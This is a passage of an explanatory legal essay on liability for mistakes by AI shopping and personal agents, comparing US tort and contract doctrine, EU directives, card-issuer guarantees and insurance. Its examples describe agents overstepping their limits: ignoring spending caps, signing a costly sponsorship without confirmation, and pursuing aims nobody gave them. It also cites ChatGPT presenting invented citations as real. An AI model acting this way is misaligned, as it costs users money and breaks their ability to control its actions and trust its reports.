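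Medical consent also does not necessarily cover negligence. In *Frisina v. Women & Infants Hospital* (2002), another case in Stein's article, patients had signed a form that mentioned the risk of an accident to their frozen embryos. A Rhode Island court held that the form did not release the hospital from liability for negligent handling. By the same reasoning, a user who accepts that 1% of purchases will go wrong has accepted only the errors that occur despite the developer's proper care.

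### The case against

In *Risks Not Assumed*, a note in the UC Davis Law Review, Chamberlain (2026) argues that courts should not apply the assumption-of-risk defence to harm caused by AI. Chamberlain reasons that modern AI is too new for many people to be fully aware of the harms it has already caused, and that those harms are too serious for developers to escape liability completely. Chamberlain also argues that the harms fall outside the doctrine's purposes and established limits, so applying it to them would make it a harmful rule again. Chamberlain accepts that companies may limit their liability in other ways and does not call for an end to AI development.

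The doctrine's history lends some support to the second argument. American courts first recognised it in 1842, for injured workers, and early decisions held that railway employees had accepted even the risk of their colleagues' negligence. Employers argued that workers accepted every risk of a job by turning up for it. States adopted workers' compensation partly in response. A rule that people who switch on an agent accept whatever it does would resemble the employers' argument.

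The argument that the public does not know the risks of AI agents will probably weaken with time, at least for ordinary mistakes. Stein recounts that courts became more willing to apply the defence of assumed risk to railways once the public knew their dangers. Millions of people now use personal agents, and many will soon have experienced or heard about a wrong order. But familiarity with small errors does not prepare people for a rare large one, and each new version of an agent may fail in new ways.

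Stein and Chamberlain could agree that most users do not yet understand the risks. But Stein would have courts keep the defence available to encourage better disclosure, while Chamberlain would have them withhold it so that companies develop their products with more care.

### Does "it can make mistakes" cover signing a contract?

Whether a warned user has accepted the risk depends on how broadly a court describes that risk. A general warning covers nearly every loss if the court describes the risk as the agent doing something unwanted, but hardly any if the court describes it as the agent promising a stranger 24,000 Swiss francs by text message.

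Courts often prefer the narrower description of the risk. In *Gardner v. Brillion Iron Works* (2014), which Stein discusses, a federal court in Minnesota held that an experienced mechanic's knowledge of the general dangers of welding was not enough to show acceptance of a different danger, a flame set off by drilling. A user who expects an agent to write a clumsy email or choose a poor hotel is in much the same position when the agent signs a contract.

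But the user does not need to understand how the technology works, any more than a driver needs to be able to explain the engine. South Dakota's highest court, in another case Stein cites, treats people as appreciating any risk that no adult of average intelligence could deny. Few adults would deny that an agent with a saved card might well buy the wrong chair, but it is much less obvious that an agent looking for a speaking slot might buy a corporate sponsorship.

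The user must also appreciate the size of the danger, which they cannot learn from a general warning such as "It can make mistakes." That warning is equally true of an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks and one that fails 400 times. The possible cost matters as much as the failure rate. If 1% of tasks go wrong and the worst result is a useless $200 chair, the average loss is at most $2 per task. If the agent can commit the user to $31,000, the same failure rate could mean an average loss of up to $310 per task.

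Sometimes even the developer does not know where a system will fail. Stein gives the example of a Tesla on Autopilot that crashed because it failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Researchers often discover such gaps only after an accident, and users can hardly accept a danger that the experts have missed. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball similarly questions whether users should answer for errors they could not have foreseen, such as those caused by an attacker's hidden instructions.

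This argument has a limit, because people can know how often a product fails without knowing why. A developer could test an agent on 10,000 purchases and publish the share that went over budget. A user who read that figure would know the risk of overspending reasonably well, even if nobody could explain the individual failures.

### Is acceptance free?

Stein expects companies to have the best chance of proving that a user chose freely when that person uses AI privately. A person who installs a shopping agent at home could have kept shopping without it. The choice is less clear with a proactive assistant such as OpenAI's Dots, whose user may not have chosen the task that went wrong.

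If an employer requires staff to use an agent and the agent overpays a supplier, the loss usually falls on the business, which chose the tool freely even though the employee did not. The lack of choice matters when the worker has to pay. For instance, a client might require a freelancer to use a particular agent and then deduct the cost of its errors from the fee.

American courts have disagreed about whether workers accept the dangers of their jobs. In *Syler v. Signode* (1992), an Ohio appeals court doubted that they do, since economic pressure may compel a worker to continue despite the danger. In *Broyles v. Kasper Machine* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected the claim of a worker who had violated company procedures by bypassing every safety precaution to repair a machine. The two rulings, both discussed in Stein's article, conflict less than they seem to, because an employer can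 make someone use a dangerous machine, but the worker in *Broyles* had decided to ignore the safeguards.

People whose job is to manage a danger may also find it hard to recover damages. Plaintiff Magazine's *Appellate Reports and cases in brief* describes a case in which a woman with Alzheimer's disease injured a carer sent by an agency. The California Supreme Court rejected the carer's claim against the woman and her husband under primary assumption of risk. A contractor paid to supervise agents and catch their errors might face the same argument, while an office worker told to use an agent to book travel would be better able to rebut it.

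### Does switching on an autonomous mode count as a waiver?

Suppose an agent has a mode in which it acts without asking for approval. Turning on that mode is better evidence that the user accepted the risk than scrolling past a warning in the terms, because it is a deliberate choice directly related to the risk.

Turning on a setting that lets an agent pay without asking is not, strictly speaking, a waiver, because it only changes how the software behaves. A waiver is an agreement to give up claims. A driver who turns on cruise control has not released the carmaker from liability if the system jams. Similarly, a user who turns on the payment setting can still expect the agent to obey a spending limit.

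The wording beside the switch could change this if it described the danger, as in "The agent may spend up to $500 and accept contracts in your name without asking," rather than just the convenience, as in "Work without interruptions." A user who agrees to the first wording can hardly complain that the agent placed an unwanted $300 order without checking. But they have not accepted the risk of a $900 order, because the wording set a limit of $500.

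The user must also make a real choice. In *Coty v. U.S. Slicing Machine* (1978), which Stein also cites, an Illinois appeals court held that accepting a risk requires a "considered choice" and that a moment's inattention is not enough. Someone who dismisses the fifth pop-up of the morning to get on with their work may not meet that standard.

Even a user who chooses carefully usually doesn't accept the risk of defects they did not know about. Stein cites a Florida case in which a patient with a surgically implanted vein filter had consented to the implant's inherent risks, but not to the risk that the device was unreasonably dangerous. Similarly, a user who turns on autonomous mode might accept the risk that a soundly built agent will occasionally use bad judgment, but not the risk that a bug will make it send the same payment twice.

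Since 1 January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow. A developer can still argue that the user knew what the agent might do and accepted the risk.

### When courts refuse to enforce a waiver

When a user loses money, the terms of service will often decide the dispute. Assumption of risk is mainly a defence to tort claims, and American courts often reject tort claims for pure economic loss, which leaves the user with a contract claim. Stein mentions an exception in which milking robots damaged a farmer's barn and cows, and the court let the tort claim go ahead because property was damaged.

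Courts refuse to enforce some waivers on grounds of public policy. The leading case is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), in which a hospital had made a patient sign away any claim for negligence before admitting him. California's supreme court struck the waiver down and listed six features of an invalid one, not all of which need be present:

- The business is of a type that is suitable for public regulation.
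- It provides a service of great public importance, often a practical necessity.
- It offers the service to any member of the public who qualifies.
- It has a decisive advantage in bargaining.
- It uses a standard contract and gives customers no chance to pay more for protection against negligence.
- The customer's person or property is under its control.

Consumer agents have most of these features. Developers offer them to the public on standard terms, and the agent controls the user's account while it works. Necessity is the feature they fit least well. Courts readily enforce waivers for activities people can do without, such as an overnight camping trip in a 2018 Wyoming case that Stein cites. A shopping agent is still a convenience for most people, though that could change if banks or public offices began to expect customers to use one. If a developer sold optional cover for mistakes,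 as Ball proposes, courts would be more likely to enforce its waiver against people who declined the cover.

A US court can also reject a term as unconscionable. It considers whether the agreement was reached unfairly, for example because the company hid the term or left the customer no choice, and whether the term itself is unreasonably one-sided. Courts usually want some evidence of both. A clause buried in the terms that made users pay for every error, including deliberate wrongdoing by the developer, would be easy to challenge. A clearly worded cap equal to one year's fees would be harder to challenge. Under that cap, a user on a $20 monthly plan who lost $700 would recover $240 and bear the other $460.

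Waivers often cover only ordinary negligence. In *Tuttle v. Heavenly Valley* (2020), a California appeals court held that a ski resort's waiver barred claims for ordinary negligence but could not bar claims for gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care. A developer might be grossly negligent if it released an agent after its own tests showed that the agent regularly ignored spending limits. Stein doubts that courts would fully enforce Tesla's warranty, which tries to limit the company's liability even for gross negligence.

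American law protects people more strongly against physical injury than against financial loss. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a term that limits a seller's liability for consequential damages is presumed unconscionable if it covers personal injury from consumer goods, but not if it covers commercial losses. It is uncertain whether these rules apply to an online agent, which looks more like a service than goods, but courts are likely to make a similar distinction. They are therefore more likely to enforce a waiver for the $700 overspend than for an injury.

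Consumers in the European Union have stronger protection. Under the 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that exclude liability for death or injury and those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the company performs badly. The second category could include a clause that denies any remedy for an agent's purchasing errors. The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so it would probably not help a founder trying to speak at a conference.

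The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 comes closer to informed acceptance. Digital services must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect. A company can fall below this standard only if it tells the consumer specifically which characteristic is deficient, and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this when making the contract. The consumer can do so by ticking a box, but a general warning in the terms is not enough. The directive entitles consumers to a repair, a price reduction or an end to the contract, and leaves compensation for further losses, such as the $700, to national law.

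### Kim's proposal for online terms

In *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents*, Kim expects terms of service to be the most common way to regulate AI in the near future, because courts and legislators have not decided who is liable for what agents do. Kim argues that such terms already made the surveillance economy possible, while lawmakers and courts held back for fear of stifling innovation.

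Under Kim's three-step framework, a court would first ask whether a term asserts the company's property rights or takes away a right the user already has. It would then identify the nature and cause of the harm. Finally, if the user suffered the harm, the court would apply the terms that assert property rights. If a third party suffered it, the company would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault.

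Suppose a developer's terms forbid customers to use its shopping agent to trade shares. Kim thinks companies should be free to set rules for the use of their products, so this rule could count against a customer who lost money trading shares. A clause that made customers give up all claims against the developer would be different, because it would take away an existing right, and Kim does not want companies to escape liability through fine print. Neither clause would protect the developer if the trading harmed a stranger.

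The two kinds of term could be hard to tell apart. "You may use the agent only if you review every purchase within an hour" reads like a rule of use, but it would also make the customer bear the loss from every unreviewed purchase. Unless courts looked at the effect of a term as well as its form, companies could rewrite their waivers as rules of use.

### What warnings would have to achieve

Stein concedes that most people do not read the terms for their apps or the manual for their drone. In court, this makes it hard for the company to prove that a user knew about a danger described in a document they never opened. It also makes it hard for the user to prove that a better warning would have made any difference.

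A signed waiver or an objective test can protect the company even if the user never chose the risk. The user then bears the loss because they clicked a button or should have known better. There may be good reasons for such a rule, such as encouraging people to take care, but it can't be justified by the user's consent.

A user's consent can justify leaving them with the loss only if the warning gave them real knowledge of the risk. They would need a roughly accurate idea of how often the agent fails at the kind of task they are delegating and how much a failure could cost. They would also need to be able to act on that knowledge, perhaps by setting a lower limit, checking more of the agent's work or doing the job themselves. If people who see a warning delegate the same tasks with the same limits as people who do not, some of them may still have weighed the risk and accepted it, but the company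 could not use the warning alone as proof that they had.

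## The view that companies selling agents should bear the losses

People who want companies to pay for agents' mistakes start from the fact that only the developer can repair the agent, although a user can set a lower spending limit or check an order. The developer decides whether to write a spending limit into the prompt, which the model may misread, or enforce it in the payment software, which the model cannot bypass. The developer can also see errors across millions of tasks, while each user sees only their own.

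Suppose an agent has 10 million users who each make one purchase a month, and a bug makes one purchase in 1,000 go over budget by $700. The 10,000 overspends cost users $7 million a month, while a one-time repair would cost the developer $2 million. A single user loses an average of 70 cents a month, too little to justify much checking, and has no way to find the bug. A developer that bears the losses would recover the cost of the repair in nine days. If users bear them instead, the developer gains nothing from the repair except keeping customers it might otherwise lose.

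Some mistakes will remain after every worthwhile repair. The developer can add their average cost to its price or insure against them, so that no single user has to pay $31,000. Judge Roger Traynor made the same argument in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a California case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. Traynor thought the company should pay even if nobody could prove carelessness, because it could guard against such accidents in ways the public could not. He also argued that the risk could be "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business." American courts widely accepted this reasoning in the 1960s, though mainly for physical harm.

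### Claims about design and warnings

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many US courts follow, a user who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The user must also show that the defect caused the harm.

If an agent spends $900 despite a $200 limit, it is easy to describe an alternative design. The model would have to ask a separate program to make each payment, and that program would refuse anything above the limit. A misread instruction would then cause no loss, because the model could not release the money. The Davos mistake is harder to prevent by design, because a program cannot easily tell which text message commits the user to a sponsorship.

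A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the company told its users. The user must show that the company should have foreseen the risk and that a reasonable warning would have prevented the harm. Many states presume that people would have followed a proper warning unless the company proves otherwise, which helps users who seldom read warnings.

But a warning does not excuse a design that the company could reasonably have made safer. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic mounted a 16-inch tyre on a slightly larger rim, and it exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker thrown into the air. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld his design claim, because a safer tyre was possible and people sometimes miss or forget even good warnings. By the same reasoning, the warning "It can make mistakes" would not excuse a spending limit that fails to block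 payments above it.

These claims require a product, and courts have often treated software as a service or as information, though that is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app to go ahead. However, that case concerned a teenager's death rather than a financial loss such as a lost deposit.

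### Herbosch's case for modest changes

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) disputes the common assumption that AI is too unpredictable for existing tort law. Herbosch analyses liability by its economic effects and concludes that AI mostly resembles ordinary products. The real difficulties arise with systems that are very complex or opaque, and with systems that bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them. Herbosch thinks these difficulties require adjustments to the present rules, not a new regime.

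Causation is one example. An injured user may struggle to prove that a better agent would have avoided the loss, but patients face the same problem when they might not have recovered even with good treatment. Many US states let such a patient collect damages for the lost chance. If a doctor's error cut the chance of recovery from 40% to 25%, the patient receives 15% of the full damages. If an agent misses the deadline for filing a claim, a court could similarly base damages on its estimate of how likely that claim was to succeed.

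Herbosch would also classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in a bottle, and the company is liable however careful it was. A flaw in a model looks more like a design defect, since every copy has it. Under Herbosch's classification, users would not have to describe a better agent, which few could do.

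Deciding when data are inadequate is difficult. An agent that misreads a Swiss invoice could be said to have had too few Swiss invoices in its data. Unless courts set a standard for what the data should have contained, developers would become liable for almost every error, which is a much larger change than Herbosch proposes.

### The malfunction doctrine

Under the malfunction doctrine in US law, a court may infer a defect even when nobody can identify it, if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes do not fully explain it. For example, if the brakes of a new car fail on the way home from the dealer, the buyer does not have to name the faulty part.

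A user could present the $200 instruction, the $900 order and the agent's log, and rule out other explanations, such as a contradictory prompt or a price that changed at checkout. Finding the chair ugly would not qualify, because even an excellent agent can choose a chair its user dislikes.

Brakes are not supposed to fail once in every 1,000 stops, but even the best models make errors at some rate. A developer could therefore argue that an occasional bad order is normal performance. That argument is weak when the user sets a numerical limit, because ordinary software can enforce one every time. It is stronger for a vague request such as "find me something comfortable."

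Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would extend the doctrine to negligence, the general law of carelessness. People who sue for negligence normally need evidence of what the company did wrong. Ramakrishnan would let a case reach the jury without that evidence if the model behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or if it clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. The jury could still find that the developer had taken proper care.

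Most writers on AI liability favour alternatives to negligence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence because the models behind today's agents do many different things and change quickly, which makes a flexible standard more suitable than rules written for goods. Negligence also gives more weight to the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders.

### Why tort law rarely covers lost money

None of these routes helps much with pure economic loss, the usual harm from a personal agent, because American courts mostly reject tort claims for it, whether they allege negligence or a defective product.

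Traynor himself drew this line in *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965). A haulier had bought a truck that bounced violently and that the dealer could not fix. He recovered about $21,000 for his payments on the truck and his lost profits, but only because the manufacturer had given him a written warranty. Without one, Traynor wrote, a buyer can be "fairly charged with the risk that the product will not match his economic expectations."

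The idea behind this economic loss rule is that a buyer and a seller can divide financial risks in their contract, whereas people don't bargain over physical injuries. Courts also worry about how far financial losses spread. If an agent misses a payment to a supplier, the supplier may be late paying its staff, who may then miss their rent.

The first reason depends on both sides being able to shape the contract, and consumers rarely can. The rule therefore leaves them with a contract that the developer wrote and that seldom contains a warranty like the one that let Seely recover.

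Courts make an exception for professionals. An accountant who carelessly prepares a tax return can owe the client the resulting penalties, even though nobody was physically hurt. If an agent makes the same error, its developer will probably argue that it sold software, not accountancy. That argument becomes less convincing as companies advertise agents as replacements for professional services, but courts have not yet settled the point. False statements are another exception, which matters most to people who think that who bears the loss should depend on what the agent told the user.

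Ramakrishnan would partly close the gap by giving developers a duty to avoid economic and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. The duty would probably apply if an agent diverted a user's savings, but not if it misread a price, because a person who did that would only be careless. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would help a user prove that the developer was careless, but the user would still lose if the developer had no duty to protect the user's money. A claim over an ordinary $700 overspend could therefore fail even if courts adopted both proposals.

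### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It creates no new right to compensation, so the user must still prove a defect, a lack of care or a broken promise, and the economic loss rule still applies. Defendants keep their other defences and may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In California, Shortwave, which made the agent in the Davos case, could therefore argue that the prompt contained conflicting instructions, but not that the agent acted on its own.

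The bar on blaming an AI's autonomy can also hurt users, because it covers people who used the AI. If an agent defames a stranger and the stranger sues the user, the user cannot argue in defense that the agent acted autonomously.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The developer is liable for damage from a defect even if it was not careless, and it cannot exclude that liability in its terms.

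The Directive also has a rule similar to the malfunction doctrine. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, though the developer may rebut the presumption. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the defect is likely.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

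- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

Financial losses count when they follow from one of these. If an agent deletes a family's photographs and recovering them costs €700, the family can claim the €700. If the agent overspends by €700 on a chair, the buyer has no claim under the Directive, because its recitals state that pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. A sponsorship fee falls outside the Directive for the same reason. National law may go further, depending on the country. French tort law has no general bar on claims for pure economic loss, while German law allows them only in limited circumstances.

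A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. But an outsider's conduct does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim. So if an attacker exploits a security defect to make an agent wipe someone's files, the developer cannot subtract the attacker's share of the blame from what it owes the victim.

OpenAI released Dots in the European Economic Area a week before the new directive's cut-off, so that version may fall under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. A substantial later update would probably bring the product under the new directive.

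The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law. It announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by Christoph Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE, found that existing EU rules give little guidance on who should pay when an agent buys the wrong product.

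### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would regulate the purchase itself. It would turn the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add new rules for digital markets. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

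Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains the provisions on agents. Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can, without human intervention, take actions with legal effects for its user, such as making contracts. Article 26 would bind any trader that offers such a system to consumers, including a shop with its own assistant and a company whose agent buys from many shops. It would not cover financial services.

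On first use, the company would have to make the consumer choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet certain criteria (such as those above a maximum price), or none. The consumer could change this choice at any time. For any contract the consumer had chosen to confirm, the agent would have to show them the key information before they committed. The recitals add that people keep their consumer rights even if they let the agent act with full autonomy.

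Article 26(4)(b) would override the consumer's setting when the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest with the merchant. The agent would have to disclose the conflict and ask for confirmation. An agent whose developer earned a $90 commission on the $900 chair would have to do this even in autonomous mode. Legal 500 compares the rule to a duty of loyalty built into the product, and notes that agents funded by subscriptions rather than commissions could still act alone in such cases.

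These duties could help a user recover pure economic loss from a wrong purchase, though they do not directly decide who pays for it. A breach would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, and EU law already entitles consumers harmed by such practices to compensation. If a consumer had asked to confirm every purchase above €200 and the agent paid €900 without asking, the consumer would have a much simpler case than under product liability law. The Commission could also fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some cross-border infringements.

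The proposal offers less to someone who chose no confirmation at all. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) criticises the proposal's wider reliance on people to protect themselves, though it does not assess the rules on agents. For addictive features such as autoplay, the proposal would mostly require companies to provide an off switch, and Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners. The choice in Article 26 could have the same problem if people pick full autonomy on the first screen just to get started. They would keep their consumer rights, but the developer could point to that choice whenever they complained that the agent had not asked.

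### What American Express has promised

American Express has gone further than most of this law. Under the terms it set out in *The next generation of commerce*, the protection against agent errors that it announced in April 2026 would cover the full transaction and other reasonable charges that follow directly from the mistake.

The conditions are narrow. The customer must hold a US credit card issued by American Express. The agent must be registered with the company and use its software for agent payments, and it must have sent American Express a record of the intended purchase, authenticated by the customer. The agent must have departed from that record. If a return is possible, the customer must start one before claiming. American Express may refuse a claim if the intention was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

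A $900 charge by an agent that had recorded a $200 limit would meet these terms. The Davos sponsorship would not, because the agent made a promise in a conversation and charged no card. Protection depends on the record as well as the mistake, so a customer who gives exact instructions is better protected than one who gives vague ones.

The cover has probably not started. American Express said it would provide the cover "in the future", with full terms to follow. The first agent payments on its system arrived in November with ChatGPT Wallet. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that purchases carry the card's usual protections, but does not mention cover for agent errors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) likewise refers to existing protections for eligible disputes.

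ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve each purchase, so if a user approves a $900 cart by mistake, American Express could treat that approval as proof that they intended to pay $900. American Express's promise would be most useful with agents that buy without asking, but those are also the riskiest for it to cover.

### What insurers cover

The standard liability policy for American businesses pays for injuries, property damage and a few other wrongs, such as defamation. It does not generally cover a customer's overspend, so a developer would need technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' financial losses when a product or service fails.

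Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions to general liability policies for harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion that also applies to errors and omissions cover. Two companies with the same type of insurance may therefore have very different protection, so a developer has to read its own policy.

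Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has guaranteed the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from AI tools that underperform. Such policies often pay out only when performance falls below an agreed level. If the agreed error rate is 2% and the actual rate rises to 5%, the policy may cover losses from the increase, but the company still has to absorb losses from the expected 2% or pass them on.

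Insurance works best when losses are independent, and agents' mistakes may not be. One faulty update could make 1% of 10 million agents overspend by $700 each in one night, for a total loss of $70 million. An insurer would have to keep enough in reserve to cover such a loss or cap what it pays. A user's home insurance is unlikely to pay the rest, because it mainly covers damaged or stolen belongings and injuries to other people.

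### Careless users and higher prices

A liability rule does not have to make developers pay for every mistake, which critics say would lead people to take less care. The EU Directive lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, and most US states do the same in product cases. A refund scheme could also leave the first $50 of each loss with the user. Someone whose agent overspent by $700 would then recover $650 and still have some reason to check the order.

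Prices would probably rise, but by less than the objection implies. If agents' mistakes cost users an average of $29 a year, users already pay that amount, but unevenly and outside the subscription price. Once the developer has to charge for it, people can compare a reliable agent with a cheap one. Charging everyone the same would be unfair, since people who order groceries would subsidise people who book $5,000 flights. Developers could avoid this by basing the charge on each user's spending limit.

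The cost of resolving claims is a more serious problem. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell estimated that legal and administrative costs roughly equal the compensation victims receive. They argued that for widely sold products, regulation and the fear of losing customers often encourage safety more cheaply than liability does. The case for making companies pay is therefore stronger for refunds that follow automatically from a record, as in the American Express terms, than for lawsuits.

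### What developers might stop doing

Developers who expect to pay for mistakes may add confirmation steps, block expensive purchases or withdraw some features. Some of that would be an improvement, because few people want an agent that promises $31,000 without asking. CERRE also argues that the current uncertainty about who is liable holds the market back, because it leaves consumers with little reason to trust agents and companies with little incentive to offer them.

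The objection is stronger when outsiders share the benefits. Suppose a service is worth $25 to its user and $50 to other people, and its expected losses are $30. The service is worth having, but a developer who must pay the $30 and can charge the user no more than $25 will withdraw it. Ramakrishnan and Herbosch both take such outside benefits seriously, but these benefits matter less for a shopping agent, whose benefits go mostly to the user, the developer and the merchant, all of whom can pay.

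Ramakrishnan also worries that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. A company that tests how often its agent ignores spending limits creates evidence that people suing it could use. Making the company pay even if it didn't know of the fault would weaken its motive to avoid such tests. But Ramakrishnan thinks no change to liability rules can fully remove this disincentive, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate risks properly before harm occurs.

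### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. If such a model overspends, the user may have nobody to sue. The developer might be a group of volunteers, or a company abroad that never charged the user and so cannot recover the loss through prices.

The EU Directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity. A company that builds the same software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects. A travel site that runs its booking assistant on a free model would therefore be liable for the damage that the Directive covers. California's AB 316 similarly applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system.

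A business that offers an agent to customers can limit what the agent can do, test it and buy insurance, even if another company trained the model. But a small business may have no insurance and too little money to pay a large claim. Lawmakers could require businesses that offer agents to carry insurance, as they do for drivers.

Nobody is in that position when a user downloads a model, connects it to a bank account and writes their own instructions. The user chose the safeguards as well as the task, so most of the reasons for making a developer pay apply to the user instead.

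## The view that losses should be divided according to control

People who want to divide losses think each party should pay for losses caused by the part of the task it controlled. A user would pay for a careless instruction, and a developer would pay for an agent that ignored a clear one. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer controls nearly everything the agent can do, while a shopper who uses a finished product controls little beyond the instruction and a few settings.

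American tort law already divides losses through comparative fault, under which a jury reduces the injured person's compensation by their share of the blame. States differ when that share exceeds half. In about a dozen, including California and New York, a user who is 60% to blame for an agent's $700 overspend still recovers $280. Most of the others give that user nothing. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia keep an older rule, contributory negligence, under which even 1% of the blame can defeat the claim.

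Comparative fault applies to tort claims, but a user who has only lost money usually has to sue for breach of contract. American courts rarely split contract damages by percentage, though they refuse compensation for losses the user could reasonably have avoided, such as by returning the chair. So dividing the loss from an ordinary overspend would usually require a new statute or a contract term.

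### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

Before a jury can set percentages, it needs some idea of what each party should have done. Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff made an influential economic argument in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) that a loss should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The court picks that party and leaves it to decide whether prevention is worth the money, rather than comparing the costs itself.

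Suppose agents make one million purchases, and one in 1,000 goes over budget by $700. Without precautions, users lose $700,000. Users could check every purchase, spending a minute on each, worth about 30 cents, and catching 90% of the mistakes. Alternatively, the developer could spend $50,000 on a confirmation step for purchases above $200. Assume 50,000 purchases, including all the mistakes, are above $200, and users still spend a minute on each and catch 90% of the mistakes.

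| | No precautions | Users check everything | Confirmation above $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running the step | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Users' time | $0 | $300,000 | $15,000 |
| Remaining losses | $700,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Total | $700,000 | $370,000 | $135,000 |

The confirmation step is much cheaper because users review only one purchase in 20. Even if they caught just half the mistakes, the total cost would be $415,000, compared with $650,000 for checking every purchase.

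The answer changes if enough of the loss comes from small mistakes. If half of the $700,000 came from 7,000 wrong items at $50 each, the confirmation step would miss all of them and the total would be $450,000, more than the $370,000 for checking everything. Only the developer sees enough purchases to tell which kind of mistake is more common, which is a reason to make it bear the loss even before anyone has calculated these totals. But for a request like "find me something comfortable," the user has the better information.

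Calabresi and Hirschoff's test puts the whole loss on one party. Comparative fault can divide the loss between a developer that showed the price in tiny print and a user who approved the order without reading it.

### Yao's three types of interaction

Courts often can't easily tell who controlled the step that caused a loss, because the user chose the goal and the agent chose nearly everything else. Yao applies the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared plans, in which people who act together have individual plans that fit together, and each person adjusts to what the other does. Yao doesn't think AI agents really share plans with anyone. But users treat them as competent partners and watch them less closely, so Yao argues that a court should look for the point where the agent departed from the plan the user had endorsed. The evidence would be the interaction log, a timestamped record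 of instructions, tool calls and approvals.

Yao distinguishes tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift, and matches each to existing legal rules. Joint planning has two forms, depending on whether the person or the AI sets the plan.

| Interaction | Legal comparison | Who would bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool use:** the person controls each step | Product defects and warnings | The developer, if the tool or its warnings were defective |
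| **Joint planning:** the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | Independent contractors | Mainly the developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| **Joint planning:** the AI gives advice and the person carries it out | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The person, if the system showed its uncertainty; the developer, if it concealed it |
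| **Autonomous drift:** the agent pursues an aim nobody gave it | An employee's "frolic", then strict product liability | The developer |

In the contractor comparison, someone who hires a plumber to fix a leak, without directing the work, is generally not liable if the plumber floods the neighbours, while an employer who controls how the work is done generally is. The "frolic" comparison comes from the law on employees. Under that law, a delivery driver who stops for coffee is still at work, but one who drives off for a weekend at the beach is not, and the employer isn't liable for what happens there.

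Yao's example of bad advice is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers would bear most of the blame if the system had labelled the citations as unverified, but the developer might be liable for misrepresentation if the system had presented them as real authorities it had looked up.

To classify a harmful step, a court would put four questions to the log:

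1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? High-risk steps include those that are irreversible, affect outsiders, have legal consequences or reach outside the user's ordinary environment.

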